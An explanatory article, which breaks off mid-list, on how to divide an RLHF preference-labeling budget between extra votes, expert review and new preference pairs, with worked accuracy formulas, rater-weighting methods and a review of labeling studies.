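# Spending an annotation budget on redundant labels or on expert review

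## Three ways to spend a labeling budget

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chatbots and other AI systems on people's judgments of their output. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a clear explanation or a tactful reply, because people can usually pick the better of two answers even when they can't state a rule for it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. Next, they collect human judgments of its responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

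A small contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, according to Lambert, and the labeling vendor delivers the data in weekly batches over roughly six weeks. AI judges now supply much of this feedback at far lower cost, but Lambert says the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. A team that buys it has a fixed budget to divide between more labels and better ones.

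### From a comparison to a score

A labeling budget is spent on preference pairs, each made up of one prompt and two AI responses. A person says which response is better. Preference pairs are also called comparisons, or items in general research on labeling. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up at the chip company NVIDIA, which collected over 40,000 pairs. Raters read a prompt and two responses from different models. They chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and justified the choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web to check facts but could not use a language model. Other projects use five grades with a tie in the middle, or eight grades without a tie. Developers often reduce the grade to a plain choice of A or B before training. The label records only that one response was judged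 better than the other, and both may be wrong.

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, the score, for each response. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects two scores to a choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores response A at 2.0 and response B at 1.0, the difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 10 and 9 also give 73%, and equal scores give 50%.

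The training penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the rater chose. Here, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The training algorithm adjusts the model to lower the total penalty over all pairs, so each label, whether correct or mistaken, pushes the chosen response's score up and the other's down.

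### What the next dollar can buy

Raters make mistakes often enough that a team has to plan for them. An ordinary rater here is a paid annotator without special credentials or seniority, such as a crowdworker hired through an open platform, and p is the probability that one label from such a rater is correct. The running example uses p = 0.7, which means the rater picks the wrong response in three pairs out of ten, compared with five for someone flipping a coin.

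A team that has one label on each of its pairs, and money left, can buy another independent label on a pair it already has. Teams usually merge these redundant labels by majority vote. The team can instead pay an expert reviewer, who costs more than a rater, to check the existing label, or it can have a rater label a new pair.

Only the relative price of these purchases matters for comparing them. Write k for the price ratio, the cost of one expert label or review divided by the cost of one ordinary label. If a team labels n pairs, collects m ordinary votes on each and has an expert review a fraction f of them, the bill in units of one ordinary label is

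cost = n × (m + f × k)

The three purchases raise m, f and n respectively. With a budget of 6,000 ordinary labels and k = 5, a value picked for round numbers (vendors' prices decide the real one), the same money covers any of these plans:

| Plan | Pairs (n) | Votes per pair (m) | Fraction reviewed (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 6,000 | 1 | none |
| Three votes each | 2,000 | 3 | none |
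| One label, then a review | 1,000 | 1 | all |
| Three votes, some reviews | 1,500 | 3 | one fifth |

The formula leaves out the cost of obtaining prompts and responses for each new pair, which a second vote on an existing pair avoids. Wang and colleagues drew prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations and generated responses with 17 existing models. This is harder for a team tuning its own chatbot. Lambert reports that preference data works best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because different models write differently. As the model changes, new pairs can include its latest responses, which extra votes on old pairs can't add.

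### Attempts, reviews and consensus

Vendors sell ready-made sequences of votes and checks. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI labs, describes two basic ones in *Pipelines*, the documentation for a labeling product. Scale AI calls the people who label an item from scratch "attempters" and the people who check the result "reviewers".

In the standard pipeline, one attempter labels the item and one reviewer approves or fixes the label before it goes to the customer. This costs 1 + k per pair. In the consensus pipeline, three attempters label the same item and software merges their answers, at a cost of 3. The customer can add a reviewer to check the merged answer before delivery, which brings the cost to 3 + k, and can also change the number of attempters. In full production batches, the customer can also see the individual answers, which is useful because the merged answer looks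 the same after a 2–1 split as after a unanimous vote.

Wang and colleagues used a stricter form of consensus. They collected three to five labels per pair and kept the three that agreed most closely. If those three lay more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3, they discarded the pair. Otherwise they averaged the three and rounded the result. Pairs with a final score of zero stayed in the published dataset, but the team did not train its reward models on them.

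Scale AI has a separate "generative pipeline" for work with no single right answer, such as writing a sentence about an image. Reviewers in this pipeline can only accept or reject a task, and a rejected task goes back to the attempt stage. According to Scale AI's *Generative Tasks with Rapid*, the company uses this design because it normally grades attempters against an answer key, and free writing has none. So it grades reviewers on test items with a known verdict, and judges attempters by the reviewers' decisions.

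Preference labels fall between these cases. They are matters of judgment, like free writing, but a plain choice between A and B leaves a reviewer little to edit. A reviewer who rejects "A" has in effect chosen B, so sending the pair back to be relabeled mostly pays for a second opinion from someone cheaper. When the label includes a graded scale and a written justification, a rejection doesn't necessarily imply the opposite choice, because the attempter may have picked the right side for a bad reason or overstated how much better it is.

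By June 2026, Scale AI was using AI agents for routine checking. According to *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026), a post by its research team, the agents compare every annotation with the project's rules, while human experts review edge cases and set the standards. The company also reports that AI labs accept 97% of its data on the first pass, which measures customer acceptance rather than the share of labels that are correct.

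### Two kinds of expert

"Expert" can mean a promoted rater or a specialist in the subject. In its help page *The Review stage*, the labeling-software maker V7 advises customers who outsource their labeling to use both, with a review by senior members of the labeling workforce followed by one by experts on the customer's own team.

A senior rater knows the labeling instructions well and has a record of applying them reliably. That helps with a careless reading or a forgotten rule, but not much with a chemistry answer that reads smoothly and gets the reaction wrong, unless the rater knows chemistry. For that, a team needs a specialist. Wang and colleagues describe qualifications a specialist can be required to have, such as a degree in a relevant subject for science and mathematics prompts, software engineering work experience for code, and fluency in the language for prompts in other languages.

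Those specialists labeled the pairs themselves, with several labels per pair, rather than reviewing other raters' work. So a team can hire experts instead of ordinary raters or in addition to them, and k has to cover both arrangements. The value of k may also differ a good deal between a promoted rater and a specialist, so a price ratio means little unless the reader knows which kind of expert it refers to.

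### Random and systematic error

The right purchase depends on why the labels are wrong. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), written for social scientists, makes the standard distinction between random and systematic error. Random error varies unpredictably from item to item and pushes the labels in no particular direction. It makes labels less reliable, so labeling the same item again may give a different answer. Systematic error departs from the intended meaning in a consistent, predictable way. It threatens the labels' validity, meaning that they measure the wrong thing, and can mislead even in a large sample.

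Random error shows up when people judge the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, ten participants returned after three days and judged the same responses again with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The responses answered the participants' own questions, so a lack of subject knowledge probably doesn't explain the changes. The sample is small, and some participants may have switched to "about the same" rather than reversed their preference.

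If a rater is right with probability p and all their mistakes are random, their two judgments of the same pair match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.7 that is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, about the rate for the "slightly better" pairs. If all the mistakes were systematic, the same rater would repeat every one, so they would agree with their earlier choices 100% of the time and still be wrong on 30% of pairs.

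*Search Arena* (2025), a study of people's votes between chatbots that search the web, found that voters favored responses with more citations, and it hardly mattered whether a citation supported the claim next to it. The estimated effect on preference was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If the label is meant to reward well-founded answers, favoring irrelevant citations is a systematic error. Most voters make it on the same kind of pair, so a second and third vote will tend to confirm it.

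This bias does not hold everywhere. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges of research answers preferred more varied citations but fewer of them, and they marked down responses whose citations did not match the reference list. Response length also had a large effect on their choices. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer than the rejected ones, even when they were no better on the qualities that matter for safety. A team therefore has to check for systematic errors by its own raters on its own prompts.

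Both kinds of error, and p itself, make sense only if a pair has a right answer, and some pairs don't have one. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) separate rater error from four other problems: instructions that are not enough to decide the case, data that lack the necessary information, questions that depend on personal values, and raters who are the wrong people to ask. If the instructions don't specify whether brevity or completeness counts for more, hiring more raters will only measure how they split. In that case, Harvey and colleagues suggest improving the instructions.

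Their study also describes how teams make this choice in practice. They reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and, in November and December 2025, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. All ten said they had to decide whether to use experts, crowdworkers, AI or some mixture. They regarded experts as the gold standard, but seven said that constraints such as cost and time kept them from using experts regularly. All ten were based in North America and half worked on legal material, so seven in ten can't be used as an estimate for AI labs that buy preference data.

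These teams instead checked their labels by cheaper means. Eight looked over a sample by hand, and seven calculated how often annotators agreed with one another. Four of the ten acknowledged that high agreement does not necessarily mean the labels are correct. Most of the managers pursued high agreement anyway, because they felt that outsiders would not accept their data without it.

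## How extra votes change a label's accuracy

Extra votes improve a label when they outvote a mistake, so their value depends on how often raters are wrong and whether their mistakes are independent. In the simplest model, every rater has the same accuracy p, and one rater's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. With three votes at p = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, since any one of the three raters could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784.

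Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010), in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, give the general formula for an odd number of votes m:

majority accuracy = Σ C(m, i) × p^(m−i) × (1 − p)^i, summed over i from 0 to (m − 1)/2

Here i is the number of wrong votes, and C(m, i) is the number of ways to pick which i of the m raters are wrong.

| Votes per pair | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
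|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.648 | 0.784 | 0.972 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.683 | 0.837 | 0.991 |
| 7 | 0.290 | 0.710 | 0.874 | 0.997 |
| 9 | 0.267 | 0.733 | 0.901 | 0.999 |

At p = 0.7, going from one vote to three raises accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, and each further pair of votes adds less: 5.3, 3.7, then 2.7. A second vote alone leaves accuracy at 0.7, because the team has to flip a coin when the two raters disagree.

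Extra votes make a label less accurate when p is below 0.5. At p = 0.4, a single vote is right 40% of the time, but the majority of nine votes is right only 27% of the time. A rater who guesses at random has a p of 0.5, so a lower p means that something in the pair leads raters to prefer the worse response, such as a fluent answer with a hidden error.

Raters also differ in accuracy. Ipeirotis and colleagues work out the case of three raters whose accuracies are p − d, p and p + d. At p = 0.7, the majority vote beats the best rater only if d is below about 0.087. Raters at 0.62, 0.70 and 0.78 do slightly better together than the best one alone. With raters at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the best one is more accurate than the vote, so a team that knows who that is would do better using only that rater's labels.

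### Buying the third vote only when two differ

A third vote can't change the majority when the first two raters agree, so a team can collect two votes and add a third only if they differ. Every pair gets the same label as it would with three votes, so accuracy stays at 0.784. Two raters differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.42 at p = 0.7, so a pair needs 2.42 votes on average. A budget of 6,000 labels then covers about 2,480 pairs instead of 2,000.

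Stopping early also saves votes when the maximum is five. If the team stops as soon as one side has three votes, it buys 3.89 votes on average and gets an accuracy of 0.837. If it instead keeps buying votes until one side leads by two, accuracy rises to p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) = 0.845 and the average falls to 3.45 votes.

These schemes take longer, because the third rater can't start until the first two have finished. They also produce labels of unequal quality. With at most three votes, a label is right 84.5% of the time if the first two raters agreed and only 70% if the third had to decide. The team could send items the first two raters disagree on to an expert reviewer instead of a third rater.

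### Estimating p from agreement

A team rarely knows p, because most pairs have no verified answer, but it can easily measure how often two raters agree. The formula for one rater judging the same pair twice also holds for two raters who have the same accuracy p and err independently on a two-way choice:

agreement a = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Early RLHF papers published agreement rates that illustrate the formula, though they are dated because raters, instructions and models have all changed. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test ranked responses. A separate group of "held-out" labelers took no screening test and produced no training data. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared asking crowdworkers for separate judgments of helpfulness and safety with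 asking for one overall preference. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) provides a more recent rate, from people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive.

| Raters | Agreement | Implied p |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, held-out labelers | 77.3% | 0.87 |
| InstructGPT, training labelers | 72.6% | 0.84 |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | 69.0% | 0.81 |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety only | 66.5% | 0.79 |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall preference | 61.7% | 0.74 |
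| *STATe-of-Thoughts*, persuasiveness | 56.0% | 0.67 |

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports 63% agreement between researchers at the AI company Anthropic and their crowdworkers. This often-quoted figure does not belong in this table because the two groups may have different accuracies. If the researchers' accuracy is q, the formula becomes (2p − 1)(2q − 1) = 2a − 1. The crowdworkers' accuracy would be 0.63 if the researchers were always right, and about 0.76 if both groups were equally accurate. The running case of 0.7 lies within that range. The comparison used only about 320 pairs, so chance alone could move the 63% by about five points either way, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was poor.

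Converting agreement to accuracy relies on assumptions that can easily fail. Accuracies of 0.7 and 0.3 both produce 58% agreement, so that figure could come from good raters or from consistently misled ones. Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014) that shared mistakes also count as agreement. In one project to mark names in text, for example, annotators tended to miss the same hard names. In the InstructGPT figures, the unscreened labelers agreed with each other more than the screened ones did, though screening is unlikely to have made people less accurate.

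Some disagreement between annotators reflects different preferences rather than error. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats each preference label as a random draw from a population's preferences. Under this view, p is the share of people who prefer the more popular response, and 72.6% agreement could mean that every pair of responses splits the population 84 to 16. Extra votes then make the label more likely to match the majority's preference, which may or may not be what the team wants.

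### When most raters make the same mistake

Independence fails most seriously when some pairs mislead nearly everyone. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. Suppose that 15% of a team's pairs contain a trap of this kind, and each rater is right on them with probability 0.3. On the other 85%, each rater is right with probability 0.77. The average is 0.85 × 0.77 + 0.15 × 0.3 ≈ 0.70, the same as in the running case, but extra votes help less:

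| Votes per pair | Every pair at p = 0.7 | 85% at 0.77, 15% at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.768 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.803 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.835 |
| Very many | 1.000 | 0.850 |

As votes are added, the majority label becomes right for nearly all ordinary pairs and wrong for nearly all trapped ones, so accuracy levels off at about 0.85. More votes can't fix the errors on trapped pairs, which make up 35% of the wrong labels with one vote per pair and 82% with nine.

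The team could not see this problem from agreement rates. In this mixed case, two raters agree on 63.6% of pairs, so the formula gives p = 0.76, but the true average is 0.70. The team would expect three votes to raise accuracy to 0.86 but would get 0.77. It could detect the gap only by checking the labels against answers that don't come from the same kind of rater.

### Weighting raters by their record

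Plain voting gives a careful rater and a careless one the same say. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Their problem was medical: combining patient histories that several doctors had taken. Applied to preference pairs, the procedure runs as follows:

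1. Make a first guess at every label, for instance by majority vote.
2. For each rater, calculate how often their choices match the current labels. The full version does this separately for pairs where A is the better response and pairs where B is.
3. Estimate every label again, giving more weight to raters with better records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In the simple version with one accuracy p per rater, each vote gets the weight log(p / (1 − p)). That is 2.20 for a rater at 0.9, 0.41 for one at 0.6, and zero for one who guesses at random. If two raters at 0.6 choose A and one at 0.9 chooses B, B wins by 2.20 to 0.81, and the probability that B is correct is 80%. A rater who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

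Passonneau and Carpenter show that the full version can also overturn a 2–1 majority. In their example, two raters choose category 1 and a more accurate third rater chooses category 2, which is the true category of 80% of all items. The probability of category 1 is then only 11%. This is partly because category 2 is so common, but if the categories were equally common, the probability would still be only 34%.

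*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies the method's main condition, which is that raters' answers must be independent given the true label. The trapped pairs violate this condition because all raters fail on the same ones. The raters therefore end up with equal weights, and the result is plain voting, with its limit of 0.85. A specialist who got those pairs right would get a lower weight, because the method would treat each correct dissent as an error.

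Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, add that the procedure needs a good starting guess and raters who are right more than half the time on average. Otherwise it can produce exactly reversed labels. Their starting method works only if one answer is clearly more common than the other. That won't be true of preference pairs shown in random order, so majority vote is a more natural starting guess for those.

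Each rater also has to label enough pairs for their measured accuracy to be reliable. In the crowdsourcing experiments in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008), many workers labeled only the minimum of 20 examples on one task. A rater whose true accuracy is 70% could easily score between 50% and 90% on 20 pairs.

Dawid-Skene weighting also requires each rater to be about equally good on all kinds of item. Gao and Zhou describe a crowd in which half the raters are 80% accurate on common items and guess on rare ones, while the other half have the opposite skills. The weighting favors the raters who know the common items and so mislabels many rare ones, whereas plain voting handles both. A team whose raters include programmers and writers could avoid this problem by estimating weights separately for each subject. Weighting is clearly better than plain voting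 when a few experts work among many people who guess.

The gain from weighting raters depends on how uneven they are. With simulated raters and three to seven votes per item, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that Dawid-Skene beat majority vote by six to seven points. The gap shrank to 3.0–3.5 points when the simulation contained no raters who were usually wrong. Both figures are probably optimistic for real raters, because simulated raters err independently by design. Snow and colleagues set real workers' weights using items with known expert answers instead of estimated labels, and accuracy rose by 4.0 points on one task and 3.4 on another. According to AWS's *Enhanced data labeling*, Amazon's labeling service also uses weighting by default for text classification, merging labels from three workers per item with a relative of Dawid-Skene.

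Plain majority voting is sometimes the best possible method. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli et al., 2026) compares it with an ideal method that knows the raters' error rates and how common each answer is. If raters are equally reliable and err equally often in both directions, voting matches the ideal method exactly when the share of items with a given answer lies between the error rate and one minus the error rate. At p = 0.7, that means between 30% and 70%. A one-vote lead, the smallest possible majority, multiplies the odds in favor of the majority answer by 0.7 / 0.3, so that answer is more likely to be correct unless the other answer is the right one for at least 70% of items.

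Preference pairs in random order split close to 50–50, so they easily meet this condition. They would fail it if the first response always came from a much stronger model. In a simulation with an 80–20 split and p = 0.7, a simple majority of three votes was 78.6% accurate, compared with 84.1% for the ideal method.

The result doesn't cover raters of unequal quality. On one real dataset with a nearly even class split and five votes per item, plain majority vote scored 88.7%, and the best weighted method scored 91.7%. Dawid-Skene scored 50.2% on the same data, about chance. The method commonly starts from the majority vote, so its low score seems more likely to come from a bad fit or a software problem than from a real weakness of that size.

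### How many non-experts match one expert

If voters err independently, the majority of nine votes at p = 0.7 is as accurate as an expert who is right 90% of the time. In 2008, Snow and colleagues tested whether combined non-expert answers could match expert labels, collecting ten answers per item from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers on five language tasks.

Only one task let Snow and colleagues directly count how many non-experts it takes to match an expert. Six experts and the non-experts rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for valence, meaning how positive or negative the headline was. Snow and colleagues scored each rater by the correlation with the average rating of other experts, where 1 is a perfect match. They then averaged the ratings of more and more non-experts until the average scored as well as a typical expert.

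| Rating | One expert | One non-expert | Ten non-experts | Non-experts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.459 | 0.444 | 0.675 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.583 | 0.537 | 0.746 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.645 | 0.563 | 0.776 | 2 |
| Valence | 0.759 | 0.530 | 0.844 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.596 | 0.340 | 0.632 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | 0.201 | 0.496 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.711 | 0.418 | 0.689 | more than 10 |

On average, it took four non-experts to match one expert. Two were enough where a single non-expert was already nearly as good as an expert, but it took five to nine where the gap was large. When labeling fear, even ten were not enough.

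For the other four tasks, the comparison is between ten non-experts and whatever expert benchmark existed:

- **Word similarity.** The averaged ratings of 30 word pairs correlated at 0.952 with an established set of human ratings, against 0.958 in an earlier study.
- **Textual entailment**, or whether one sentence follows from another. The majority matched the expert labels on 89.7% of items. Experts had agreed with one another on 91% and 96% of items in different parts of the data.
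- **Order of events.** The majority was right 94% of the time on which of two events came first. No expert rate existed for this simplified task.
- **Word meaning.** Workers chose among three senses of "president" and matched the expert labels on 99.4% of 177 examples.

None of these tasks required specialist knowledge, so the results may not apply to pairs on chemistry or law. They do show that expert labels can be wrong. The only mismatch on "president" came from a sentence about the Egyptian president, which the expert data had marked as the head of a company. The workers voted nine to one against that label.

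## Repeating labels or labeling new items

Taking the majority of three votes raises the accuracy of a pair's label from 0.70 to 0.784, but the same money would buy one label on each of three pairs. Accurate labels are only a means to a good reward model, and a model can learn a lot from unreliable labels because random mistakes on different pairs tend to cancel out.

### What a noisy label is worth

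Learning theory supplies a rule of thumb for this. If the errors are random, n labels teach a model about as much as

n × (2p − 1)²

correct ones. To see roughly why, suppose that better responses tend to have a clearer structure and that the model has to discover this from the labels. Each correct label is a point of evidence for it, and each wrong label is a point against. On average, n labels leave a surplus of n × (2p − 1) points. The surplus also varies by chance, because the responses differ in many other ways, and this variation grows only with √n, whether the labels are right or wrong. So the surplus is √n × (2p − 1) times as large as the chance variation. For N correct labels the figure is √N, and the two are equal when N = n(2p − 1)².

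*To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2014) uses a formal bound with the same factor. The number of examples that guarantees a given error rate grows in proportion to 1/(2p − 1)², apart from a logarithmic term.

At p = 0.7, one label is worth 0.4² = 0.16 correct labels. A majority vote of three labels is right with probability 0.784, so it is worth 0.568² = 0.323 correct labels, but it takes three labels to get.

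| Plan for each item | Labels bought | Accuracy | Worth in correct labels | Worth per label bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 1 | 0.700 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Two votes, a third if they differ | 2.42 | 0.784 | 0.323 | 0.133 |
| Three votes | 3 | 0.784 | 0.323 | 0.108 |
| Five votes | 5 | 0.837 | 0.454 | 0.091 |

Labeling new items is better than repeating labels for any p above 0.5. Taking a majority of three votes multiplies 2p − 1 by 1 + 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1.5. The square of that factor is at most 2.25, so three votes are worth at most 2.25 times as much as one but cost three times as much.

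This applies only to random error. New items repeat a systematic error just as extra votes do.

### The cost of preparing an item

So far new items have cost nothing beyond their label. Let x be the cost of preparing one item, again in units of one ordinary label. A single label now costs 1 + x and three votes cost 3 + x, because the team prepares the item only once. The two plans are equally good when

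0.16 / (1 + x) = 0.323 / (3 + x)

which gives x ≈ 0.97. Once an item costs about as much to prepare as to label, three votes are as good a purchase as three times as many chances to be wrong. If the team buys the third vote only when the first two differ, voting catches up much sooner, at x ≈ 0.40.

The table shows what a budget of 6,000 ordinary labels is worth, in correct labels, at p = 0.7.

| Cost to prepare an item (x) | One label | Two votes, a third if they differ | Three votes | Five votes |
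|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 960 | 800 | 645 | 545 |
| 0.5 | 640 | 663 | 553 | 495 |
| 1 | 480 | 566 | 484 | 454 |
| 3 | 240 | 357 | 323 | 341 |

The break-even ratio of item cost to label cost also depends on the raters' accuracy, p. For a plain majority of three, it is 0.68 at p = 0.6, 1.7 at p = 0.8 and 4.1 at p = 0.9. Accurate raters make few errors for a second and third label to correct, so repeating labels makes sense only when items are expensive relative to labels.

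For most preference pairs x is small, because a team can reuse existing prompts and generate the responses for very little. Most of the cost is labeling, since a rater has to read the prompt and two long answers, perhaps check some facts, and decide. Each additional rater has to repeat all of this work. Other tasks can have a much larger x. To decide whether two web pages describe the same product, for example, someone first has to extract the product details from both pages, and after that a judgment may take seconds.

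Prompts written by experts are the main exception. Suppose a specialist spends 15 minutes writing a hard physics question, at three times an ordinary rater's hourly pay, and a rater needs 15 minutes to judge a pair of answers. Then x = 3, and three votes per pair are worth about a third more than single labels for the same money. Using each question for six pairs of responses would bring x down to 0.5, though the model learns less from pairs that share a question than from pairs with different ones. Judging the answers may well require a specialist too. If ordinary raters are right less than half the time on such questions, neither repeated nor single labels from them will be useful.

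### When repeated labels won anyway

According to the rule, repeating labels should never pay when items are free. Early experiments did not bear this out.

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (*Get Another Label?*, 2008) took 12 standard datasets of about 1,000 to 8,600 examples each. They hid the correct labels and simulated raters by flipping each label with probability 1 − p, where p is the probability that a rater is correct. They trained a decision tree, a model that classifies an example through a series of simple questions. They held back 30% of the examples and tested the tree against the correct labels for those.

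One experiment trained models to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Starting from 100 examples at p = 0.6, with new examples free, buying more labels for the same examples gave a better model than labeling new ones. Starting from 50 examples at p = 0.8, labeling new examples gave the better model, because repeated labeling soon made the original labels nearly perfect but 50 examples were too few to learn from. Sheng and colleagues concluded that the choice depends on whether label quality or the number of examples is limiting the model.

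They then set the cost of preparing an example at three times the cost of a label and bought five labels for each example. At p = 0.6, repeated labeling beat single labeling on 11 datasets and tied on the twelfth. The rule of thumb also favors repeated labeling here, giving a value per unit of cost of 0.017 for five labels and 0.010 for one. Averaged over the datasets, the advantage of repeated labeling grew as examples became more expensive to prepare.

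The 2010 extension by Ipeirotis and colleagues used eight of the datasets and a different score, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On the mushroom data at p = 0.6, ten labels per example beat single labels even when examples were free. This contradicts the rule, under which ten votes are worth only about half as much per label as single votes. But the single-label plan was at some disadvantage because the dataset has only about 8,100 examples and the plan ran out of new ones.

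Both studies also tried training on all the votes instead of only the majority label. After a 2–1 vote, the example goes into training twice, with the majority label weighted two thirds and the other label one third. At p = 0.6 this did at least as well as majority voting, and at p = 0.8 it made no difference. By the reasoning behind the rule of thumb, three votes used this way are worth about 0.12 per label at p = 0.7, compared with 0.108 for a majority vote and 0.16 for a single label.

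### Models that memorize mistakes

The decision trees probably account for much of the disagreement with the rule. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from people's ages who counts as a senior citizen. If the model can only choose a cutoff age, a few wrong labels hardly matter, because no single cutoff can fit them, and extra examples near 65 help place the cutoff. A model that can divide the ages into any number of separate ranges will instead create a small range for each wrong label. The more patterns a model can fit, the more it can benefit from clean labels.

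One experiment used artificial data with 50 features, a budget of 500 labels and simulated raters with accuracy p = 0.75. Logistic regression and support vector machines, which can draw only fairly simple class boundaries in such data, did best with one label per item. Decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbor classifiers did best with repeated labels. Repeated labels helped deep trees more than shallow ones, and they helped logistic regression more when the data had more features.

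With decision trees, schemes with up to five or seven votes per item helped most at a rater accuracy of p = 0.65, and the scheme with up to three votes helped most somewhere between 0.65 and 0.75. The running case of 0.7 is therefore close to the accuracy at which voting helps most. Voting helps less with the least accurate raters because at p = 0.55 even seven votes leave a label quite unreliable.

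Labeling new items worked better with larger budgets. With trees and p = 0.75, repeated labeling was ahead at first, but single labeling overtook it at around 60,000 labels. At p = 0.55, it did so at about 4,000. With few labels, a tree can't separate the pattern from the mistakes, but with many, the correct labels outnumber the mistakes nearly everywhere.

Lin and colleagues ran logistic regression on 12 real datasets with simulated raters and a labeling budget equal to half the examples in each. When rater accuracy was p = 0.55, repeated labeling beat labeling new items only on the five datasets with 100 or more features. With decision trees, repeated labeling nearly always won, but the trees were less accurate than logistic regression. So a team could sometimes gain more by changing the model than by changing its labeling plan.

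It is hard to tell from this which group a reward model belongs to. Like the trees, it could memorize almost any set of labels, because it is a large neural network. But it starts as a language model already trained on a great deal of text, so it depends less on the labels. Experiments with neural networks are a better guide than experiments with trees.

### Judging raters from single labels

One argument for repeating labels is that it shows which raters are careless. The Dawid-Skene procedure needs overlapping labels to identify them. With one label per item, the only evidence about each item is the rater's own label, so the procedure estimates that every rater is perfectly accurate.

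Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, get around this by using the trained model as the second opinion:

1. Train a model on the labels as they are.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the model's predictions, and estimate the rater's accuracy from how often they match.
3. Train the model again, counting each label according to how likely it is to be correct given who supplied it.

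Two rounds were enough in the experiments. The method works if each rater has labeled many items and the model has learned the general pattern without memorizing the wrong labels. Like Dawid-Skene, it fails when most raters make the same mistake.

Their theory guarantees that single labels are best when raters are right at least 82.5% of the time. At p = 0.7, their bound on the model's error is lower with three labels per item than with one. But the bound is only an upper limit, and it penalizes noise more heavily than the rule of thumb does. In the experiments, single labels remained best at much lower accuracies.

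The first experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images, and 100 simulated raters. About a fifth of the raters were always right, and the rest guessed. With the number of labels fixed, the new method did best when each label went to a different image. A Dawid-Skene version did better with up to five labels per image than with one, because it needed the overlap to find the good raters, but the new method still had the lowest error. The ImageNet experiment used 1,000 simulated raters and 1.2 million labels, and tested one to nine labels per image. The new method again did best with one.

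The third test used labels from real raters on MS-COCO, a collection of pictures of everyday scenes. About nine people had marked which of 80 kinds of object appeared in each picture used in the test. Khetan and colleagues fixed the budget at 35,000 annotations, varied the number per picture from one to seven, and got the best result with one. When they trained on all the annotations for every picture, the method for combining them made only a modest difference. On a score where 1 is perfect, majority voting reached 0.433, Dawid-Skene 0.447 and the new method 0.451, compared with 0.512 for a model trained on the reference labels.

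The result for single labels therefore depends partly on the training method. A team that wants to use it should at least record who labeled each pair, which costs nothing and makes this kind of weighting possible later.

### Spending 12,000 annotations

The most direct test of the choice on language models is by Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*. They fixed a budget of 12,000 annotations and compared three ways of spending it:

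- 12,000 items with one label each
- 4,000 items with three labels each, merged by majority vote
- 10,000 items with one label each, followed by two more votes on the 1,000 items whose labels looked most likely to be wrong

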